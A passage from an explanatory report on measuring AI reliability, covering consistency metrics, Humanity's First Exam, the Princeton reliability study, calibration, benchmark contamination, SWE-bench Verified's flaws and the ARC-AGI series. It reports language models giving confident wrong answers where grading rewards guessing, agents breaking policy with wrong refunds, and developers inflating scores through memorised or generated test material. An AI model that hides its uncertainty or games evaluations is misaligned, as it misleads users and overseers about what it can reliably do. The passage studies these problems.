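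The test itself also had faults. When Yao and colleagues inspected 40 failed runs, they traced four to mistakes or ambiguities in the customer's instructions, which they then corrected. In other cases the simulated customer accepted a bad recommendation without checking it. The grader also passed an agent that returned an item without first asking the customer to confirm, even though the shop's policy requires confirmation.

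These results are now dated, but later tests have kept both the method and the measure. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes a successor, τ²-bench, which has tasks in which both the customer and the agent can use tools, as happens in technical support. Researchers at Princeton University still report a substantial gap between pass@k and pass^k for every model they tested.

### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026, Google DeepMind published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), the most direct test so far of whether leading models can do easy things every time. It contains 544 prompts on elementary skills such as counting objects, simple arithmetic and following formatting instructions. In one, the model must count how many coffee mugs at the front of a photograph have no steam rising from them. In another, it must give the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon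 sign.

The prompts in Humanity's First Exam come in 136 families of four. Each family has a seed prompt and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the underlying logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Of the families, 79 include images and 57 are text only (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). DeepMind keeps 432 of the prompts private so that developers can't train on them.

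Kelly and colleagues started with embarrassing failures that people had shared on social media, and used them to work out a list of 23 basic skills. They then wrote new seed prompts, each of which had to meet three conditions:

- it tested a single skill;
- at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got it wrong at least once in four runs;
- it was simple to explain, easy for people without special knowledge, and surprising for a leading model to fail.

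This produced 321 candidates, from which the final families came. Faisal adds that at least three of four human raters had answered every final seed correctly.

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models, running each prompt six times without search or coding tools. Their main measure, family pass^4, requires 16 correct answers, four on each of the four prompts in a family. Family pass@4 gives credit for a family that the model solves at least once. They call the difference between the two measures the Family Reliability Gap.

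The scoring penalizes a single error heavily. Suppose a model answers 23 of a family's 24 runs correctly. If Kelly and colleagues use the estimator from τ-bench, the prompt with the error scores C(5, 4) / C(6, 4), or 5/15, and the whole family scores one third.

The top five models scored between 96 and 98 per cent on pass@1 and 100 per cent on family pass@4. On family pass^4 they averaged 85.8 per cent, ranging from 80.5 for Google's own flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, to 92.4 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Claude Fable 5.2, which Mollick judged to be almost generally intelligent that same month, scored 73.7 per cent, so it evidently still made simple errors. The weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6 per cent, though it had solved nearly every family at least once. The models therefore have similar capability on these tasks, but their consistency varies widely.

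GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8 per cent of single answers right. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have got all sixteen answers right in about 70 per cent of families (0.978 to the sixteenth power). The actual figure was 92.4 per cent, so most of its errors must have come from a small number of families. On this test the best model resembles system B more than system A, and its developer could in principle find the weak spots and work on them.

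Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of all wrong answers, while 58 per cent of the families include images, which suggests that vision is a weakness. Misjudged positions, directions and paths made up 31 per cent of the total, and miscounted objects another 23 per cent. Longer reasoning before answering helped much less with images than with text and symbols, perhaps because it does little to correct a misread picture.

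Kelly and colleagues used only seeds that some model had already got wrong at least once, so the exam excluded questions that the whole panel always got right. The scores would be the same whether questions like the seeds made up 1 per cent or 30 per cent of the easy questions people ask. GPT-6.2 Astra's 7.6 per cent shortfall is therefore not an estimate of how often it would fail on ordinary easy questions. Estimating that would require a random sample of those questions, including ones that every model always gets right.

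Five models with four runs each had 20 chances to fail, so even a question that each model gets wrong only 2 per cent of the time would have a one in three chance of getting through the filter. But the filter favours the kinds of failure that the panel had, so a model with different weaknesses could do well on the exam and still fail other questions that are just as easy.

Human raters also made mistakes on these questions, averaging 90.8 per cent on a single attempt, according to Faisal, which is below the best models' pass@1. If those mistakes were random, only about a fifth of people would get all 16 answers in a family right. But human mistakes may well cluster, as the models' do, and someone who cared about the result would probably check their work. Without a human score for family pass^4, the exam can't show that models are less consistent than people at these tasks. It does show that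 the models fail to use abilities they have, and it allows a fair comparison between models that face the same prompts. With 136 families, the leading scores have a margin of error of roughly 4 to 7 points either way, so small differences in rank mean little.

### How many trials a claim of reliability needs

Sixteen correct answers in a row are weak evidence of high reliability. A system that fails 4 per cent of the time would still get sixteen in a row right more than half the time. Testers need many more trials to support a claim that failures are rare, and they can calculate how many with elementary statistics.

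If a system's true failure rate is p, the chance that it completes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. When no failures occur, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent. Taking logarithms gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. It takes about 300 trials without a failure to support a failure rate below 1 per cent, and about 3,000 to support one below 0.1 per cent. If one trial fails, supporting a rate below 0.1 per cent takes about 4,700 trials.

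Such a bound applies to the average over the mix of tasks in the trials. If the testers ran 3,000 different tasks once each, some of those tasks could still fail every time. Showing that each of 100 tasks fails less than 0.1 per cent of the time would take 3,000 runs of each, or 300,000 in all. Repeated runs of a few tasks are also poor evidence about other tasks. Each model in Humanity's First Exam gave 3,264 answers, but these covered only 136 families. Even a perfect score could show only that the failure rate on new families of the same kind is below about 2 per cent (3/136).

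Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli considered flight-control programs that may fail no more than about once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, testing would need 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running side by side would still need more than three centuries. Butler and Finelli also rejected the shortcut of running several separately written programs and multiplying their failure rates. The multiplication is valid only if the programs fail independently, and establishing that would take just as much testing.

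Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), using Bayesian statistics, which starts from a prior belief and updates it on the evidence. If the testers begin with no idea of the failure rate and then see n clean trials, the chance that the next m trials will also be clean is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). When m equals n, this is about one half, so after 3,000 clean trials the odds are roughly even that the next 3,000 will include a failure. Someone with good reasons to trust the system before the test can be more confident, but the test itself can't supply those reasons. Littlewood and Strigini considered the usual ones, such as a careful development process and a good record with similar programs, and concluded that they fall far short of supporting the most extreme claims.

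Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to do this. If the fleet's death rate was close to the human rate, estimating it to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same hundred cars.

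Language models are much easier to test than cars or aircraft. A developer can run 3,000 short tasks in parallel in an afternoon, so it is feasible to test a claim of 99.9 per cent reliability at one well-defined task. Grading is often harder. If a grader misses half of all failures, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles from 3/n to 6/n. If it wrongly fails 1 per cent of good answers, it will report about 30 failures in 3,000 trials of a perfect system, and someone will have to check each one. For open-ended work like that in CoworkerBench, testers first have to agree on what counts as a failure.

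All of these calculations assume that the trials resemble real use and that the system stays the same. Millions of miles on dry motorways are little evidence about driving on city streets in snow. For a general-purpose assistant, 3,000 clean trials support a failure rate below 0.1 per cent only for requests like those in the test. The count also restarts when the developer changes the model. The old version's record can still give some reason to trust the new one, but only to the extent that both are likely to fail in the same cases, which is hard to judge from a record with no failures.

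## Predictability, and whether reliability rises with accuracy

Predictability is the degree to which someone can tell beforehand which tasks a system will fail. A system that fails one task in ten is much easier to use if those failures are predictable. The prediction may come from the system's stated confidence, from a user who has learned what the system is bad at, or from an evaluator who estimates the chance of success from features of the task.

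Consistency limits how accurate these predictions can be. If failures are random across tasks, the best possible forecast for every task is the average success rate. If the same tasks always fail, perfect prediction is possible in principle, but only once those tasks have been identified. The system's confidence estimate after an attempt can be more accurate than a forecast made beforehand, because it can take into account how the attempt went.

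### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds. For example, it should succeed on about 80 per cent of the tasks to which it gives 80 per cent confidence. Discrimination is how well its confidence separates successes from failures. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the share of all pairs of one success and one failure in which the success had the higher confidence, counting ties as half. Random confidence scores about 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

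A system can do perfectly on one of these and badly on the other. In this example, two agents each solve the first four of five tasks:

| Task | Outcome | Agent P's confidence | Agent Q's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | success | 80% | 60% |
| 2 | success | 80% | 60% |
| 3 | success | 80% | 60% |
| 4 | success | 80% | 60% |
| 5 | failure | 80% | 50% |
| **Calibration score** | | **1.00** | **0.58** |
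| **AUROC** | | **0.50** | **1.00** |
| **Brier score** | | **0.84** | **0.82** |

Agent P is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answer to check. Agent Q's confidence is far below its accuracy, yet a user who checked only the answers with confidence below 55 per cent would catch its one failure.

To compute the calibration score, a tester groups answers with similar confidence and finds the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group. The tester then averages the gaps, weighted by group size, and subtracts the result from 1. Agent Q has a gap of 0.4 on a group of four answers and 0.5 on a group of one, so its average gap is 0.42 and its score is 0.58.

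The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. If c is the confidence on a task and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure,

Brier score = 1 − average of (c − y)²

The Brier score used here is 1 minus the mean squared difference between a system's stated confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. Statisticians usually leave out the subtraction, so that lower is better. A system gets the best expected score by stating its true chance of success, but the score also depends on accuracy. An agent that succeeds at rate a and always reports confidence a scores 1 − a(1 − a), which is 0.75 at 50 per cent accuracy and 0.95 at 95 per cent. In both cases, users can't use its confidence to judge which tasks it is more likely to get right.

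### How the Princeton study measured reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University have made the fullest attempt to measure predictability alongside the other three parts of reliability. They chose these four parts because standards for aircraft, nuclear plants, cars and industrial processes all require some version of them. Nuclear regulators, for instance, model thousands of ways a reactor could fail. They measure the four parts with twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

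| Part of reliability | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed |
| | Kinds of action | 1 − average difference between two runs in how often they use each action |
| | Order of actions | 1 − average share of steps that must change to turn one run into another |
| | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the standard deviation of cost, time and so on, divided by the mean |
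| Robustness | Tool faults | accuracy with faults ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| | Data formats | accuracy with changed formats ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| | Wording | accuracy with paraphrased requests ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration | as above |
| | Discrimination | AUROC |
| | Brier score | as above |
| Severity | Compliance | share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
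| | Harm | 1 − average severity of the worst violation, among tasks that have one |

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, using the Brier score as the measure of predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report severity separately because an agent that behaves well 99 per cent of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1 per cent would still get a good average.

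Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. The first was GAIA, whose 165 questions require an agent to browse the web, read files and reason over several steps. The second was the airline part of τ-bench, the customer-service test. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the remaining 26.

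Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers then repeated the tests with three kinds of disturbance. GPT-4o rewrote the requests in the style of hurried users, with typos and abbreviations. The software renamed data fields and changed date and time formats. It also injected faults, such as timeouts and server errors, into 20 per cent of tool calls. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

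### What it found

Calibration improved clearly across model generations, especially in Anthropic's Claude family. On GAIA, Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident. But on τ-bench, every agent was still badly overconfident, and only the newer Claude models had improved somewhat.

Discrimination improved much less. On GAIA, most models could identify some of their failures, but newer models were little better at this than older ones and sometimes worse. On τ-bench, most models' confidence picked out failures no better than chance, although Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. In Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the online dashboard of results, discrimination ranges from 0.54 to 0.75, a narrower spread than calibration's 0.36 to 0.93. Based on the tracker's average accuracies, 12 of the 15 agents had a lower Brier score than they would have got by always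 stating their average success rate as their confidence.

Rewording requests lowered accuracy more than tool faults did. Averaged over the tracker's 15 agents, accuracy was 97 per cent of normal with injected faults, 95 per cent with changed formats, and 86 per cent with reworded requests. Rewording did less harm on τ-bench, where an agent has few possible actions, than on GAIA, where a slight misreading can start a completely different web search.

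The fault test was milder than it sounds because, according to the study's published pseudocode, the software that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with success chances of 30, 50 and 70 per cent. All three retries fail only about one time in ten, so an agent would see an error on about 2 per cent of its calls. *Claw-Eval* (2026) injected errors and delays into up to 60 per cent of calls. The chance of solving a task at least once in three runs hardly changed, but the chance of solving it in all three fell sharply. For Claude Opus 4.6, the most resilient model, the gap between these two chances grew from 9.9 to 20.5 percentage points.

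Consistency improved little, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Violations became less severe, and the newest models broke far fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Compliance on the tracker ranges from 0.67 to 0.99.

### Does reliability lag behind accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy. Across the tracker's agents, the two rise together, with a correlation of about 0.92, but the gains in reliability are smaller. Between the least and the most accurate agent, accuracy rises from 16.7 to 80.0 per cent, while reliability rises only from 0.69 to 0.85.

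Accuracy and reliability scores are hard to compare, because even the weakest agent starts at 0.69 on reliability and has less room to improve. It is somewhat fairer to compare how far each score falls short of perfect. Between the same two agents, the failure rate falls by about three quarters and the shortfall in reliability by about half, so reliability still lags, but by less than in the raw scores. The results on GAIA are better evidence for the claim, because GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors there but no more reliable.

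Rabanser and colleagues designed their metrics to be independent of accuracy, but outcome consistency can't be. If m is the average success rate over all tasks, then

average of (2p − 1)² = (2m − 1)² + 4 · Var(p)

Here Var(p) is the variance of the success rate from task to task. It can't be negative, so accuracy, m, sets a minimum of (2m − 1)² for outcome consistency. An agent with 50 per cent accuracy can score anything from 0 to 1, but the minimum is 0.64 at 90 per cent accuracy and 0.96 at 99 per cent. The minimum also rises towards 1 as accuracy approaches zero, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. The tracker's results follow this pattern. The agent with the lowest outcome consistency, 0.55, has 50.3 per cent accuracy, while the agents with 16.7 and 80.0 per cent accuracy score 0.80 and 0.85.

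One way to remove this effect is to measure how far an agent's consistency is above the minimum possible at its accuracy, as a share of the distance from that minimum to 1. This share equals Var(p) / [m(1 − m)]. At any accuracy, it is 0 if failures are spread evenly over the tasks and 1 if the agent always fails the same ones. In the tracker's data, it averages about 0.76 for the four most accurate agents and 0.65 for the other eleven. Consistency therefore seems to have improved slightly more than higher accuracy alone would explain. The correction is rough because the tracker averages its figures over two quite different benchmarks.

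The first version of the study calculated outcome consistency wrongly. It divided the sample variance of each task's results by p(1 − p) and subtracted the ratio from 1. With five runs, that ratio is 1.25 whenever the results are mixed, so the score came out negative and the software replaced it with 0. An agent that succeeded four times out of five therefore scored 0, as did one that succeeded three times, whereas the corrected formula gives them 0.36 and 0.04. The corrected formula still scores agents slightly too high. An agent with an even chance of success on every run should score 0, but it would score 0.2 on average, because five runs can't split evenly and often split four to one or five to none by luck. The final version of the study also blocked three ways agents could reach GAIA's answers, including through copies of the test on the web.

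The overall score depends on the choice of weights. Outcome consistency counts for one ninth of it, the same as steadiness in cost and other resource use. Discrimination has no separate weight, and the agent in third place scores 0.54 on it, barely better than chance. One criticism, from a review of the first version on PREreview, a site for preprint reviews, is that the study gives users no method for choosing weights and may count the same quality twice if the metrics are correlated. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) avoids the problem by keeping the metrics separate and recommending that testers set a minimum for them before the runs begin.

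The two benchmarks cover a narrow sample of what agents do. τ-bench has only 26 tasks, so each task counts for almost 4 per cent of the score. The researchers used one harness per benchmark, so another harness could give a different reliability profile. They also set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it, which probably makes agents look more consistent than they are at the higher settings people often use.

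Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, applied four of the metrics to CORE-Bench, a test in which agents rerun the code behind published research. They ran five OpenAI models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, five times each. The agents succeeded on 93 per cent of runs, and the most accurate agent was also the most consistent, as one would expect arithmetically at such high accuracy. However, their reported confidence averaged only 32.1 per cent, and none beat chance at discrimination. Their confidence was related to the number of tool errors in a run, but that number was unrelated to success. These underconfident agents were as badly calibrated as the overconfident ones on τ-bench, so good calibration on one kind of task may not carry over to another.

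### Whether enough capability makes reliability redundant

Two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways unless that accuracy is nearly perfect. An agent that is always right is also consistent, and it can be perfectly calibrated by always stating 100 per cent confidence, so some people argue that developers should simply keep raising accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues accept that this would work if accuracy became nearly perfect, but reply that current models are far from that on realistic tasks, and that evaluators keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve.

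The point about harder benchmarks is weaker than it looks, because an employer's work doesn't become harder whenever researchers publish a new test. An agent may well approach perfect accuracy on a fixed job, as several have on CORE-Bench. *New Paper*, a shorter account of the study by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, gives a better answer by putting the accuracy needed for unsupervised work where mistakes have serious consequences at between 99.9 and 99.999 per cent. An agent that processes 10,000 insurance claims at 99 per cent accuracy still gets 100 wrong.

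They doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach such figures, though they admit they could be wrong. If the trend in their data continued in a straight line, agents would reach perfect reliability in about three years. They expect progress to slow instead, with the step from 90 to 99 per cent about as hard as the step from 99 to 99.9, but the study does not test this.

### Failures on easy questions

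Language models can fail at tasks easier than ones they have already done, though users often assume they won't. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou et al., *Nature*, 2024) tested models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on tasks such as addition, anagrams and geography, with questions graded by how hard people would find them. Larger and more heavily fine-tuned models got more answers right, but none had a level of difficulty below which it could be trusted completely. Earlier models often avoided questions they couldn't answer, whereas later ones more often gave a plausible wrong answer, and human checkers missed many of these.

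Those models are now old, and newer ones avoid some of their failures. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled out the word and counted one. By November 2026 the best models were getting nearly all single answers right on Humanity's First Exam. Failures on easy questions are therefore rarer, but users still cannot safely stop checking answers at any level of difficulty.

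Developers can also reduce a model's tendency to answer every question. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, the company's o4-mini model declined to answer 1 per cent of questions, while the later GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52 per cent.

### Predicting success from what a task demands

If human difficulty is a poor guide to a model's failures, evaluators can instead describe a task by the abilities it requires. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) does this for abilities such as logical reasoning, attention, knowledge of natural science and the ability to model what other people think. According to *Scales++* (2025), GPT-4o uses 18 rubrics to rate how much of each ability a question requires, from 0 to 5. The evaluator compares these ratings with a model's past successes and failures to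 build a profile of its abilities. Once a new question has been rated, the evaluator can use the profile to predict whether the model will answer it correctly.

A chemistry exam question might rate 4 for scientific knowledge and 1 for reasoning, while a logic puzzle might rate 0 and 4. A single difficulty score could put them at the same level, although a model that knows a great deal but reasons poorly would probably pass the first and fail the second. The Epoch Capabilities Index estimates a benchmark's difficulty from models' scores on it, so it can't rate a question that no model has tried. The rubrics can be applied to such a question because their ratings depend only on the question itself.

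The list of demands limits how accurate the predictions can be. A model may fail a question that rates close to 0 on every scale because a word splits awkwardly into tokens or because four mugs overlap in a photograph, and these are the failures that surprise users. The ratings also come from a language model, which may misjudge a question's difficulty in ways that other language models share. If a model solves a question on only half its runs, even perfect ratings can predict only a 50 per cent chance of success.

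### How grading can reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that ordinary grading gives developers a reason to build models that hide their uncertainty. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs L points and "I don't know" earns 0. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) · L

Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer loses L points, and "I don't know" scores 0. A model with probability p of being right then has a positive expected score from answering only when p is greater than L / (1 + L). It should therefore answer only if it is more than 50 per cent sure when the penalty is 1, 75 per cent when it is 3, and 90 per cent when it is 9. With no penalty, any guess that has a chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues found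 that nine of ten widely used benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know".

OpenAI's SimpleQA results show how much the penalty matters. The last two columns apply the formula to its published percentages, in points per 100 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty of 1 | Score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 | −201 |
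| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 | −56 |

On plain accuracy o4-mini wins by two points, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later paper in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy called an open rubric, which states the scoring rule in the question itself. They gave SimpleQA's 4,326 questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tried a safeguard in which the model answers twice and declines if the answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who cared about the leaderboard would have rejected it. Under the open rubric, it raised every model's score at every penalty for wrong answers. When the penalty was zero, the safeguard picked the better of the two answers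 instead of declining.

All four models declined more often as the stated penalty rose, but overconfidence kept them from declining nearly often enough. Without the safeguard, each scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, and would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question.

The calculation proves that ordinary grading rewards guessing, but it doesn't prove that models guess for this reason. Developers don't publish enough about their training to settle that, and GPT-5-thinking-mini shows that a developer can train a model to decline often even though most leaderboards penalize declining. The same incentive may still help explain the weak discrimination in the Princeton study. GAIA and τ-bench, like most agent benchmarks, count it as a failure when an agent hands a task back, so an agent that correctly recognizes it is about to fail and stops scores no better than one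 that continues and fails.

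## Held-out tests with unseen questions and new kinds of task

Held-out tests measure how well a system handles cases kept out of its training. Some contain new questions of a familiar kind, such as fresh school word problems for a model trained on thousands of others. These questions come from the same distribution D as the training questions. Other tests contain a kind of task the model has never met, so D itself changes. Good results on new questions of a familiar kind support a claim of competence at that kind of task, but a claim of general competence also requires good results on new kinds of task.

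Testers often can't tell whether they have measured performance on unseen questions of a familiar kind or on a new kind of task. A puzzle that is new to every human player may closely resemble a million puzzles that a developer generated to train the system.

### How test scores become inflated

Contamination raises a model's score by letting it memorise answers. If a model has memorised the answers to a share q of the questions and gets a share p of the others right, it scores q + (1 − q)p. For example, a model that can solve 60 per cent of the questions without memorisation will score 70 per cent if it has memorised the answers to a quarter of them.

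A developer can also inflate a score without training on any test questions, by using the test to choose between versions of a model. Suppose 100 versions all have a true accuracy of 80 per cent, and the developer tries each on the same 500 questions and publishes the best result. Each score has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 points, due to chance, and the highest of 100 independent scores is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The published score will therefore be about 84.5 per cent. With 50,000 questions, the same procedure would add less than half a point. Real versions of a model share many mistakes, which makes the effect smaller.

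This is a mild form of adaptive overfitting, in which earlier test scores shape later systems. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described an extreme form in *The Ladder* (2015). On a test of 500 yes-or-no questions, a contestant could submit 500 lists of random answers, flip every answer in the lists that scored below half, and then take a majority vote of all the lists. The vote would score about 79 per cent on that test and 50 per cent on any other.

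ImageNet tests how well programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. By the late 2010s, researchers had been tuning models to the same 50,000 test images for most of a decade, which might have inflated the scores. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues followed the original procedure to collect 10,000 new images and ran existing models on them. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models kept almost the same order, and each point of progress on the old images corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new ones. If tuning had inflated the scores, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, because they had gone through the most rounds of it, but they lost slightly less than older models.

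The new images were probably harder. Recht and colleagues had matched them to the old ones by the share of paid labellers who agreed with each label. Each image had only a few votes, so these shares were noisy, and new images that looked as clear as the old ones were on average less clear. Logan Engstrom and colleagues, in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), corrected for this and accounted for all but about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop. ImageNet's ranking of models had held up after a decade of reuse, but a careful attempt to redraw the same distribution still lowered every score by more than ten points. The re-test did not test for contamination from the web, because most of these models had trained on a fixed set of images.

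For language models, contamination is the larger worry. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI had people write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that matched the popular GSM8K test in human success rate, number of steps and size of answers. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, and scores in the Phi and Mistral families fell at almost every model size. Scores for the leading models at the time hardly fell. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's questions tended to show larger drops, which suggests that these models had partly memorised the questions.

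GSM1k showed that any exposure to GSM8K made little difference to the leading models' scores, perhaps because they could already solve such problems. It could not show that they had never seen GSM8K. Even the models whose scores dropped the most solved many of the new problems. These results are from 2024 and cover only school arithmetic. A model can be good enough at easy problems that contamination doesn't affect its scores on them, yet still rely on memory for hard ones.

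### The decline of SWE-bench Verified

Contamination and faulty grading built up together in SWE-bench Verified, a leading benchmark of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024. Each task comes from a bug report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model is given the report and the code and writes a fix, and hidden tests check whether the fix works.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 per cent). The most common fault was a test that required details the task never mentioned. In one case the tests imported a function called get_annotation, so a correct fix failed if it used another name. Other tests checked for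 work outside the task description. For example, one task described a single bug, but its tests covered three.

The audit covered only tasks that a strong model often failed, so the share of faulty tasks is probably lower in the whole benchmark than in the audited set. But the 82 faulty tasks it found are 16 per cent of the benchmark's 500. A model that could pass none of them would score at most about 84 per cent, however good it was at programming. The best published score rose from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in the six months before the audit.

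Models still passed some of these tasks, which was the first sign of contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter named edit_only, which the description didn't mention. The model's written reasoning included the detail that the software project Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points on the benchmark, slightly more than the total gain over the six months, though some of the passes may have been lucky guesses.

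OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each task over 15 turns, varying its prompts to draw out anything they remembered. GPT-5 could see the correct fix while it asked, so a second model checked that it hadn't given too much away. All three models could reproduce parts of some tasks or their original fixes. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash produced the description and the fix for one task from its identification number. The results show that models from three companies had seen some of the material, but they can't be used to correct any model's score because OpenAI didn't publish a count of memorised tasks.

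OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The same probe found fewer and milder cases of memorisation there, and no model reproduced a complete fix. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the older benchmark "flawed". Switching to SWE-bench Pro solves only part of the problem, since a change of harness moved Claude Opus 4.5's score on that test by almost ten points.

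### Private, dated and generated questions

To test a model on questions it hasn't seen, testers can keep the questions secret, write them after the model's training has ended, or generate new ones for each test, but none of these methods is completely reliable.

Secret questions leak when the model runs on its developer's servers, because the tester has to send them there. They also leak slowly through published scores, as in Blum and Hardt's example. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the questions for mistakes. OpenAI's engineers could find the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified because they had both the tasks and the fixes.

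Test questions can be public if they were published after a model's training ended. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain and colleagues, 2024) collects programming-contest problems with their publication dates, so testers can compare a model's results on problems from before and after the end of its training. DeepSeek's coding models of the time did much worse on problems that one contest site published after about September 2023. The later problems may simply be harder, which testers can check by running a model whose training ended later. If the first model did better on the earlier problems because it had seen them in training, the second should show no drop at the same date. Each new model needs newer questions, so successive models are scored on different sets. An agent with web access may also look up the answers.

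A program can generate an unlimited number of new test questions by filling a template with new names and numbers or building puzzles from a set of rules. But a developer can do the same and train a model on the results. If the developer's generator resembles the tester's, the model will have trained on thousands of similar questions, even though each test question is new. The test can then support a claim about that kind of question, but it provides no evidence about new kinds.

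### The ARC-AGI series

François Chollet created the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019 to go with a definition of intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle uses a different rule, so memorised answers don't help. The rules draw only on ideas that psychologists think people acquire very early in life, such as objects, symmetry, and inside and outside.

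The puzzles remained difficult for AI systems for about five years. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), scores for the GPT family rose only from 0 per cent with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5 per cent with GPT-4o in 2024. Then o3, an early reasoning model that OpenAI had trained on the public example puzzles, scored 75.7 per cent, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computation.

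ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with puzzles that take people about five minutes each instead of 30 seconds. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,455 teams entered that year's contest and that the winner reached 24 per cent on the private puzzles. Contest entries have to run offline on limited hardware, and larger commercial models were already scoring higher by December. *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (The Decoder, 2025) describes how the start-up Poetiq reached 75 per cent on the public puzzles that month by adding its own prompts and code to GPT-5.2.

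The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the series, doubts that these gains came entirely from solving unfamiliar puzzles. Its report on the third test, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), explains how a developer could get around a private test set. The developer asks a model to invent puzzles in the same style, has it solve them, discards the wrong solutions with an automatic check, and trains on the rest. After millions of puzzles, most of the private ones would be similar to something in the training data.

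The report includes one piece of evidence that ARC material had entered training. The foundation gave Gemini 3 Deep Think grids of plain numbers without naming the test or its colours, yet the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is ARC's colour code. This shows that the model had been exposed to ARC data, but not how much the exposure raised its score or whether anyone intended it. Because of this exposure, ARC-AGI-2 had partly become a test of new questions of a familiar kind.

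### What ARC-AGI-3 asks of an agent

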